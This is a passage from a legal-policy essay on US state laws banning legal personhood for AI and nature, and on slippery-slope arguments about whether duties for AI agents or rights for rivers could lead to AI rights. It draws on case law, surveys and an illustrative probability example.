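| **Utah** | AI, nature, animals and objects | Law since 2024; House 58–11, Senate 19–6 | Liebman |
| **Oklahoma** | AI and other inanimate objects | Failed in the Senate in 2026 | HPPR |
| **Ohio** | AI alone | Not passed; in a House committee in April 2026 | Ohio House of Representatives |
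| **Kentucky** | AI alone | Announced in September 2026 | James |

### What Utah's definition blocks

Utah defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual, or of a person other than an individual, such as a company. Suppose the state wanted to forbid AI agents by law to lie to customers about prices. The agents would have a duty but no rights, which would make them legal actors in O'Keefe and colleagues' sense. Whether Utah's ban on AI personhood would block this law depends on whether a court takes "rights and obligations" to require both or just one of them.

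On one reading, personhood means having both rights and obligations. A governmental entity then breaks the rule only if it grants both, so it may impose duties alone on an AI or give rights alone to a lake. On the other reading, the rule bans granting either, just as a rule against damaging "the parks and roads" of a city forbids damaging either. The state then could not impose duties on an AI or give rights to a lake.

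The text gives some support to the package reading. The drafters put "or" between the two kinds of person and "and" between rights and obligations, so they knew the difference. The other reading could also conflict with older Utah laws, which require people to give some animals food, water and shelter, and allow trusts for pets. Liebman regards these as rights that animals already hold. If holding any right made an animal a person, a judge who enforced a pet trust might be violating the ban.

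Two of the bill's supporters seem to have shared this view. Senator Michael Kennedy said the Legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without giving it "rights to be a person". Brooks said legislators could enhance the rights of a lake or stream, and had done so before.

But the campaigners had asked for something close to this. Their proposal would have given the lake rights and a representative, and Inside Climate News describes no duties for it. If the package reading is right, the ban doesn't clearly block the campaign it was meant to stop. It would block New Zealand's approach, which gives the Whanganui River the rights and duties of a legal person, but could allow Ecuador's, which gives nature rights and no duties. A court might find that result too strange to accept and decide instead that the lake can have legal protections, even ones called rights, but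 cannot sue in its own name.

A duty for AI agents fits more easily within the law. The sponsors never objected to telling an AI what it must not do, and a legislature does not normally "grant" a duty. The fit is less certain if the agent also owns a fund for paying fines, because it then has a right as well as an obligation. Utah's definition does not specify how many rights and obligations add up to personhood.

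The other states' wording leads to different results. Idaho's law contains no definition, so the outcome there depends on the court's theory of personhood. The American lawyer John Chipman Gray, whose 1909 book set out the conventional definition of a legal person, thought that anyone with duties but no rights was still a person. A judge who followed Gray would have to treat imposing a duty on an AI agent as granting it personhood, which Idaho forbids, but a judge who thought that a person needs both rights and duties would not.

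North Dakota's definition of a person normally keeps duties from AI as well as rights. For example, a statute that forbids "a person" to practise medicine without a licence normally doesn't cover an AI. But the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", in the version of the code published by Counsel Stack, or unless another law defines the word differently. Legislators could therefore impose a duty on AI agents just by naming them.

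Ohio's bill is the only one of the six whose summary expressly bars AI from being liable. An AI agent could not owe damages, but the ban on "bearing liability" might still allow a duty of conduct, such as a duty not to deceive, if a human had to pay for any breach.

#### Could a later legislature repeal the ban?

Utah's Legislature included itself among the bodies that may not grant personhood, but in American law an ordinary statute cannot stop a later legislature from repealing it. Legislators in 2030 could make the Great Salt Lake a legal person by passing a new law that says so and amends the old one. An amendment to the state constitution would also override the ban.

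The clause would still give a court reason to read an ambiguous future law on AI agents as not creating a person, so legislators would have to be explicit if they wanted to create one. It binds everyone else much more firmly. A city council cannot recognise a lake as a person, and a judge cannot do so by developing the common law, which is the route the campaigners for Tommy and Happy had asked New York's judges to take.

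The Nonhuman Rights Project challenged Utah's law in January 2025, arguing partly that it violated the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case that May as non-justiciable, meaning the dispute was not one for the court to decide, so the ruling did not settle what the definition means.

### Liebman's criticism

Liebman, who directs an animal law programme at the University of San Francisco, argues that the Idaho and Utah laws conflict with both leading theories of legal personhood. On what he calls the orthodox theory, anything with legal rights or duties is a person. Cruelty laws in both states already give animals some rights, so animals would be persons of a limited kind, yet the statutes deny that they are.

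The other is Visa Kurki's theory, which treats personhood as a bundle of separate elements, such as owning property, suing and being liable. An entity can have some of these without the others, and no sharp line divides persons from everything else. Liebman asks what a ban on personhood would then mean. If it forbids every element, it conflicts with pet trusts and cruelty laws. If it forbids only having all of them at once, it achieves almost nothing, because even infants lack some. If it forbids having too many, the limit is unclear. Liebman asks, for example, whether a city could tax AI as long as it gave the AI no rights.

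He concludes that "person" has no stable legal meaning and that politics determines what it means. Across the two states, Republicans voted 162 to 5 for the bills and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. He also thinks that calling animals and nature nonpersons makes violence against them easier to justify, and that letting companies remain legal persons shows whose interests the laws serve.

The argument about vagueness is the strongest of these. A conflict with scholars' theories matters less, since legislators can give a word their own meaning. Liebman argues that defining a person as a human being doesn't answer the vagueness argument, because the definition only lists who counts, without explaining why, and doesn't fit companies. A supporter could say that companies are humans acting together, as the majority in Happy's case did. But Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that some companies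 now rely on AI to run them. Idaho preserves a company's personhood regardless of who runs it, so an AI could control a legal person without being one. Ohio's ban on AI in leadership positions would prevent that.

The political explanation fits Idaho and Utah better than the other states. North Dakota's Senate voted unanimously for its bill, Oklahoma's bill had a Democratic co-sponsor, and Kentucky's has a Democratic sponsor. Liebman himself calls the politics of AI personhood ambiguous.

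Courts have often told campaigners for animals to ask the legislature. He also urges judges to decide such cases themselves, because the hearings in Idaho and Utah were full of mistakes. Those mistakes are a good reason to doubt that legislators considered the issue carefully, but a weaker reason to expect better from judges. The court ruling on the Ganges and the Yamuna, for example, left open who would pay for a flood.

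### The case for the laws

Kalantry thinks the sponsors reasoned badly, because they equated persons with genetic humans while continuing to recognise companies. But she agrees, for better reasons, that AI should not be a legal person at present. Unlike an AI, a company that injures someone usually has its own assets. If the AI were legally responsible, a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car might be able to sue only the car and not its manufacturer. Requiring developers to give each AI some money or insurance would help only if the amount were large enough, and nobody knows how much harm AI could do. Courts also rarely let claimants recover money from a company's owners, so Kalantry doubts that they would do so reliably with AI.

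Another argument is that a mistaken ban is easier to correct than a mistaken grant of personhood. A legislature can repeal a ban in one session, but once AI agents own property and have made thousands of contracts, removing their status would disrupt everyone who deals with them. Hoel and Aguirre, who think personhood for frontier AI would be disastrous, add that these systems increasingly resemble swarms, which makes it harder to say what the person would be. However, if some AI systems do have interests, a ban would deny them this form of protection while it lasts.

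The laws also leave the decision about personhood to a body that can work out the details. Norm Thurston, a Utah representative who supported the bill, warned that personhood for animals would raise difficult questions about guardianship. New Zealand's negotiators spent years answering such questions for one river. A judge who declares a lake a person during a lawsuit has no budget to give it and little opportunity to plan for its debts.

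The argument about liability doesn't apply to nature, because nobody made the Great Salt Lake or uses it to avoid liability. The case for denying personhood to lakes has to rest on the other arguments, or on Brooks's view that ordinary environmental laws protect them better. That view is less convincing because the lake has shrunk under those laws.

Denying personhood to an AI doesn't make any human liable for the harm it causes. The Idaho and Utah statutes contain no rule about who pays when an AI agent causes harm, so a victim could still find that no person had breached a duty. Kalantry describes a recent California law that addresses part of this problem more directly by preventing defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI acted autonomously. California did not have to decide whether the AI was a person to do this.

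## Do rights for rivers make rights for AI more likely?

The sponsors of the Idaho and Utah laws feared that personhood for rivers and animals would spread to AI. Critics of O'Keefe and colleagues fear that an AI agent with legal duties will eventually get rights too. Both are slippery-slope arguments. The argument from duties to rights looks weaker if the law can keep the two apart, as it does for nature in Ecuador. But because a river became a legal person without having a mind or being able to obey a law, the argument from rivers to AI looks stronger.

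### Logical and causal slopes

*The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* (Mayo, 1992) describes two versions of the slippery slope argument that philosophers have traditionally distinguished. In the logical version, anyone who accepts the first step has no consistent reason to refuse the later one. In the causal version, there may be a good reason to stop after the first step, but taking it makes people less likely to stop.

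Suppose a statute gave AI agents a duty not to commit fraud, on the grounds that anything able to understand a contract should have the legal status of an adult. That reason would also support letting agents own property, so the slope would be logical. If the stated reason were only that agents can understand the rule against fraud, nothing about property would follow. The slope could still be causal, because voters might come to support AI rights after ten years of seeing agents in court.

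In his 1985 article *Slippery Slopes*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer distinguished slippery slopes from "excess breadth", the problem of a reason that covers too much. As Mayo summarises it, a slippery slope in Schauer's sense leads from an "instant case" that is acceptable in itself to an unacceptable "danger case", and people can at least state the difference between the two. Schauer worried that someone other than the person who framed a principle would later have to apply it and might get the distinction wrong.

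Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slope more broadly, as any case where a decision that someone might support materially raises the chance that other people will later make a decision which that person opposes. Schauer thought that every slope depended on vague language or limited understanding. Volokh disagrees, because later voters may understand a line and still prefer to draw it somewhere else. The disagreement matters for AI because a duty is easy to tell from a right. That clarity offers some protection if Schauer is correct, but it may offer very little if Volokh is.

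Mayo doubts that the logical and causal versions can always be separated. An employer who improves one worker's conditions may worry that fairness will oblige him to do the same for every worker, or only that the others will expect it. But the others would expect it because they thought fairness obliged him. Similarly, "it has duties, so it deserves rights" could be a bad argument and still lead to rights for AI if enough legislators believed it.

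### From duties to rights

Suppose a parliament bans AI agents from defrauding customers. Ten years later, someone proposes that agents should have the right to own property, arguing that they have earned it by obeying the law well.

Cases of rights without duties give opponents of AI rights a principled reason not to extend rights to AI agents. A newborn's rights depend on her interests, not on her obedience, so an agent's record of obedience is the wrong kind of evidence that it should have rights. Someone proposing rights for the agent would need to show that it has interests, or that people would benefit if it owned property.

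If researchers found good evidence that some AI systems can suffer, the example of the newborn would favour giving those systems rights and would no longer support stopping at duties.

Later legislators would also have to accept the stopping point. The philosopher Wibren van der Burg argued that a society that can stop now can also stop later, so it need not stop yet. Volokh replies that there is "a different 'we' involved". The people who vote for duties today won't be the only people voting on rights in ten years, so the useful question is whether others are *likely* to draw the line in the same place.

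#### How a majority could slide without changing its mind

Imagine a nine-member committee that decides the status of AI agents.

- Four members want agents to have both duties and rights, and would accept duties alone as second best.
- Three want duties alone, and would rather leave agents outside the law than give them both.
- Two would like to leave agents outside the law, but think duties without rights would be the worst result of all. If agents must have duties, these two would give them rights as well.

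A proposal to give agents both rights and duties at once fails by five votes to four. A proposal for duties alone passes by seven to two. A later proposal to add rights passes by six to three, with support from the first four members and the last two. The committee has then adopted the combination it first rejected, although no member's views have changed.

Volokh calls this same pattern an equality slippery slope and illustrates it with nine judges deciding which insults the constitution protects. The slope occurs only if some people consider the halfway position the worst one. The debate about AI includes such people, since Alexander and colleagues expect hybrid statuses to make the law incoherent.

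The existing cases could change the votes of the last two members. If they object to any split between rights and duties, they might reconsider once they notice that the law already gives infants rights without duties. If they then came to prefer duties alone to duties with rights, the proposal to add rights would fail by five to four. But if they object because duties without rights resemble slavery, the example of infants will not reassure them, since infants have rights without duties.

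#### O'Keefe on keeping the option open

In his August 2025 post, O'Keefe accepts that duties would make rights "easier" to grant later, though not obligatory. He describes this as creating "optionality" about personhood.

This answers the logical version of the argument but not the causal one, which O'Keefe accepts. O'Keefe counts this as an advantage, because nobody yet knows whether AI rights are desirable and it is useful to be able to grant them easily if they turn out to be. That is reasonable for someone who is undecided, but for someone confident that AI rights would be harmful, the same flexibility is a drawback of imposing duties.

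At least one supporter of AI personhood already uses O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal for AI legal actors to support his own. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, suggests placing AI systems in operating companies within holding companies controlled by humans. He cites the legal actors proposal as one of several approaches that converge on the need for new institutions, and says his structure would preserve the constraints O'Keefe and colleagues want while adding property, contracts and access to courts. He also hopes it would allow trust to build gradually and lead to "expanded agency". O'Keefe and colleagues take no position on personhood, so Brensing is using their proposal as a first step towards a goal they did not adopt.

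Mayo thinks a slippery slope needs intermediate cases, because a single sudden change isn't one. For AI, the intermediate steps could be small. An AI agent with duties might first get a fund for paying fines, then permission to sue anyone who stole from the fund, then a hearing before a court ordered its deletion. Each step would have a practical reason that has little to do with whether AI deserves rights.

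### From rivers to AI

New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, even though the river has no mind and can't obey the law. An opponent of rights for AI in New Zealand can still argue that rights should be only for beings with minds, or only for beings that can obey the law, but can't say that the country's law has always required either.

Dropping the requirement that a rights-holder have a mind matters more for AI, because many people doubt that any AI has one. Dropping the requirement that it be able to obey laws mostly helps simpler systems, such as a program that only generates pictures, since capable agents can probably obey laws.

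Companies have no minds of their own and infants cannot obey the law, yet both had rights before rivers did. An Indian temple deity has neither a mind nor the ability to obey the law, at least as far as a court can tell, and such deities owned property long before the river's 2017 Act. The river therefore adds less to the case for AI rights than it seems to. It is a recent and well-known example, and unlike a company it is not made up of people, unless one counts the communities that the Act includes in Te Awa Tupua.

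#### How writers use the comparison

Joshua Gellers, who defends personhood for robotic dogs, is one of several writers who bring nature into arguments about AI, but their purposes differ. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites New Zealand's Whanganui River and Ecuador as evidence that legal personhood is elastic, but doesn't take a side on robot rights. Chesterman also mentions New Zealand and Ecuador, but opposes legal personality for AI, which shows that someone can accept the comparison as proof that such personality is possible without treating it as a reason to grant it.

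Brensing relies mainly on companies, foundations, states and international organisations to show that legal persons need not be conscious. If an advocate of AI personhood can make the case without rivers, removing them as an example would not weaken it much.

Critics of AI rights mostly object to the effects on people. According to Lima and colleagues' summary, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that giving AI a legal or moral status would draw attention away from humans and towards mere tools. Another worry is that AI rights could let people escape liability. This worry does not apply to a river, so a person can consistently support the Whanganui settlement and oppose rights for AI.

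The river also needed committed supporters, not just the absence of a barrier. Whanganui Iwi regarded it as an ancestor and had pressed their claims for well over a century. A similar direct grant of rights to AI would need people who cared as strongly about particular systems. Such attachment is conceivable, since Chesterman recalls that people who talked to Eliza, a simple 1960s program that imitated a therapist, often believed that it understood them. But the attachment would have to be widespread, and a parliament would have to think it deserved legal recognition.

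Governments can also give AI a legal title without using rights for rivers as a precedent. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for a robot called Sophia, and Tokyo gave a chatbot online "residency". Chesterman calls such gestures publicity stunts.

### How one step could lead to the next

Volokh tries to replace the slippery slope metaphor with specific ways one decision can make another more likely. Four are relevant here. He warns that it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another, so the evidence for each of the four is indirect.

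#### A cheaper next step

Money spent to carry out one decision can buy equipment or knowledge that a later decision would also need. Volokh's example is a city deciding whether to put video cameras on its streets. Suppose 20% of voters oppose cameras altogether, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want both. Suppose 30% of the voters who like cameras think they cost too much. Cameras alone then win 56% of the vote, while cameras with face recognition would have won only 42%. Once the cameras are up, cost is no longer an objection, and face recognition wins with 60%.

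Giving AI duties could make it easier to grant AI rights. To enforce a duty, a court has to know which agent breached it. O'Keefe expects the law to need rules on when several copies of a model count as one actor, and on how to apply legal tests about mental states to AI. Letting agents own property would also require rules on copies, because a bank can't open an account for an agent without knowing which copy may use it. A country that had already settled this for fraud cases would have removed one of the main practical objections to letting AI own property.

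Rights for rivers save much less of this work, because New Zealand's negotiators had to work out how to represent something that cannot act. A two-person office that meets to consider a lease would be a poor model for an agent that makes thousands of contracts a day. Company law is a more useful model, and Brensing is developing a pilot that uses limited companies in the European Union.

#### Changed attitudes

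People sometimes infer that a policy is right because it is the law. Volokh thinks this is often sensible, since nobody has time to work out every question alone. He cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracts rose from 43% to 57% when respondents heard that Congress had enacted them. He expects a larger effect when an issue is complicated and people have no firm view of it, which describes the legal status of AI fairly well.

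Lima and colleagues asked 1,270 online users in the United States to rate 11 possible rights for future AI systems and robots from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, participants opposed every right except protection from cruel treatment, which scored 0.17. They most opposed a right to own assets (−0.98), followed by a right to life (−0.96).

Each participant then read one of four short messages and answered again. The most effective message gave examples of non-human rights holders, including the Whanganui River, and raised support by an average of 0.41 points among the 306 people who read it. A message about women, slaves and children, whose rights the law has limited or denied, raised support by 0.13 points.

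The result is some evidence that hearing about rivers makes people more open to rights for AI, but there are several reasons for caution.

- The message also described companies. The largest changes were for making contracts, suing and owning assets, and the first two are rights that the message explicitly linked to companies. The river may have contributed little.
- Every group read a message that leaned towards rights, and none answered twice without reading one. Some of the change may come from simply being asked again.
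- Participants answered minutes after reading, so the experiment can't tell us whether the effect lasts.
- Support rose, but no right moved from average disagreement to average agreement.

The team repeated the experiment with 164 people chosen to match the US population by age, gender and region. The two samples ranked the rights in a similar order.

People also supported protection from cruelty less when the statement said that robots should have a *right* to it. Lima and colleagues suggest that a statement that doesn't mention a right sounds like a new duty on humans. If so, many people want to forbid cruelty to robots without giving robots a claim-right. Some lawyers describe animal cruelty laws in the same way, as forbidding cruelty without giving animals a claim-right.

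A second survey, Martínez and Winter's *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), asked 1,061 US adults about legal protection for nine groups, including companies, animals, the environment and AI. It told participants to assume that the AI could feel pleasure or pain. Only about a third supported personhood for AI, or standing to bring a lawsuit, in at least some cases, the lowest figure for any group. Participants therefore supported the environment more than AI even when told to imagine an AI with feelings, which most people would not attribute to a river.

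Other research suggests that many voters would still require a mind before granting rights, although New Zealand's Parliament did not. A 2022 editorial, *Should Robots Have Standing?*, describes a study by de Graaf and colleagues, who found that attitudes to robot rights depend largely on what people believe robots can think and feel.

Both surveys predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so most respondents had probably never had a long conversation with an AI. Support for AI rights may have risen or fallen since then, so the surveys are better evidence of how people compare AI with rivers than of current support.

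People also infer different things from a law depending on why they think it passed. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, which reprints part of the 2003 article, Volokh writes that a law changes attitudes through its justifications "as they are perceived". A New Zealander who sees the Whanganui Act as redress for broken promises to Māori learns nothing about AI from it. A foreign reader who knows only the headline that a river is now a person might conclude that anything can be a person.

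#### Precedent

No court has to extend the Whanganui Act to AI, because the Act concerns one river and Parliament can decide other cases as it likes. Judgments on nature's rights could in principle affect cases about AI, because a court that follows an earlier judgment may have to apply its reasoning to new cases. As Volokh notes, supporters of such judgments can usually find a narrow justification, such as the risk of losing a species, but later judges may not accept that limit.

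Within environmental law, earlier measures clearly influence later ones. *Putting the Rights of Nature on the Map*, by the Global Alliance for the Rights of Nature, points to repeated phrases such as a river's "right to flow" and an ecosystem's "right to exist". Ecuador's Constitutional Court ruled on the rights of a forest and, within about a year, on those of a single monkey.

The influence of granting rights to one entity weakens quickly as courts consider less similar ones. A provincial court in Ecuador would not extend the Los Cedros ruling from a forest to a wetland. Five years after the Whanganui Act, New York's highest court refused to treat Happy the elephant as a person. If judges hesitate to extend rights to a wetland and an elephant, they are unlikely to extend them to software by analogy with a river.

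Precedent is a greater risk when the law moves from duties to rights. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Vermont held that same-sex couples must have all or most of the legal benefits of marriage. It reasoned in part, as Volokh discusses, that legislators had already allowed such couples to adopt children and had banned discrimination based on sexual orientation. Those laws did not mention marriage, but they undermined the state's reasons for refusing those benefits. Similarly, a state that had recognized in law that AI agents can understand and obey legal rules would find it harder to argue in court that agents understand nothing, though it could still argue that they have no interests.

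AI rights could spread through recognition between countries in a way that river rights could not. Chesterman expects that if one state gave AI systems legal personality, others would probably recognise it. An AI agent registered as a person in one country could make contracts in many others, whose courts might then have to decide whether to recognise its status. Foreign courts don't need to decide this for the Whanganui River, which lies entirely within New Zealand.

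#### Political momentum

Legislators rarely know how strong a movement is, so they look at whether it has been winning. A victory on one bill can therefore help the movement with the next, even if nobody has changed their mind about the merits. Volokh cites American gun control campaigners who hoped that an early win would make their opponents look weaker.

The rights-of-nature movement has had many wins. *Putting the rights of nature on the map* (Putzer, Lambooy and colleagues, 2022) identified 409 initiatives in 39 countries. A later map, *The Rights of Nature, A Growing Movement* (Putzer, Cook and Pollock), shows 495 between 2006 and 2024, in 40 countries and territories. The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a database run by researchers, now lists 599 in 56 countries.

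These totals exaggerate the number of new rights. The database covers a wider category than rights of nature, and its entries include a European directive on environmental crime, a charter that a Welsh town council adopted in June 2026, and an unsuccessful request for information from the Swiss government. Some of the growth from 495 to 599 may come from what the researchers chose to count.

Personhood for rivers and other waters has spread more slowly since 2017. Within months, India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that made the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons. In 2021 a county in Canada passed a resolution on the rights of the Magpie River. In 2022 Spain gave legal personality to the Mar Menor, a coastal lagoon, and the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor records that the country's Constitutional Court approved the law in 2024. The Earth Law Center lists a court case for Peru's Marañón River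 as a recent landmark. Other measures, such as Panama's 2022 national law, give rights to nature in general.

Momentum can fail even within one movement. Ecuador has the most ambitious constitution on rights for nature, but Cepeda-Hanley reports that the Vilcabamba River case was the only one decided in nature's favour during Rafael Correa's presidency, from 2007 to 2017, and that the low success rate discouraged people from suing.

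Momentum from rights for rivers would help AI only if the movement that won those rights also wanted them for AI, or if legislators confused the two causes. Resilience's *The growing push to grant legal rights to nature* (2026) quotes a description of the movement as "led by Indigenous peoples". Its campaigners want to protect land and water, which doesn't commit them to supporting rights for AI. A senator who sees them win learns that environmental and Indigenous groups are powerful, but learns nothing about the power of campaigners for AI.

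Volokh accepts that a first step can also make the feared next step less likely, for instance by energising the other side. In Idaho and Utah, rights of nature campaigns have so far made AI rights less likely, because campaigns elsewhere helped persuade legislators to pass nonpersonhood statutes that cover AI as well as nature.

A ban on AI personhood could make it easier to impose duties on AI. Volokh argues that a constitutional right to own guns would lead some gun owners to accept registration, because they would no longer fear that it would lead to confiscation. A statute that ruled out AI personhood and expressly allowed AI duties might similarly reassure legislators who fear that duties would lead to personhood, though less than a constitutional rule would.

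### An example with invented probabilities

The existing cases could lower the chance that AI gets rights through duties while raising the chance that it gets them directly. Whether the overall chance rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. The numbers below are invented to show how the effects combine.

Suppose that over the next 20 years there is a 50% chance that a country imposes duties on AI agents and, if it does, a 20% chance that those duties lead to rights. The chance of rights by this route is 10%. Suppose there is also a 4% chance that the country gives AI rights directly, as New Zealand did for the river, with duties playing no part. The 10% and 4% cover different ways for the first rights to arrive, so the total chance is 14%.

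Now suppose that legislators use infants and rivers to justify giving AI duties without rights, and the chance that duties lead to rights falls from 20% to 12%. The chance of rights by that route then falls from 10% to 6%. But the example of rivers also makes a direct grant of rights more likely.

| | Rights through duties | Rights granted directly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the cases** | 10% | 4% | 14% |
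| **With the cases, if rivers have a small effect** | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| **With the cases, if rivers have a large effect** | 6% | 10% | 16% |

The stopping point lowers the total by four percentage points, so the total rises only if rights for rivers add more than four points to the chance of a direct grant. A smaller effect is more plausible because precedents have little influence on distant cases and surveys show low support for AI rights. The answer also depends on which rights are meant, because protection from cruelty is much more popular than property rights and would be more likely to be granted directly.

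The stopping point matters less in a country that is unlikely to impose duties. If the chance of duties is only 10%, the cases lower the chance of rights through duties from 2% to 1.2%. The small effect of rivers, two extra percentage points, outweighs that fall and raises the total from 6% to 7.2%. With these numbers, the cases reduce the total only where the chance of duties is above 25%.

These calculations assume that the examples of infants and rivers don't change the chance of duties, which may be wrong. Volokh points out that people often reject a policy they like because they fear what it will lead to. If the examples of infants and rivers reduce that fear, more legislators will vote for duties. Suppose the chance of duties rises from 50% to 80%. The chance of rights through duties is then 80% of 12%, or 9.6%, and adding the 6% chance of a direct grant gives 15.6%. That is higher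 than the original 14% because duties would be much more likely to exist, even though they would be less likely to lead to rights.
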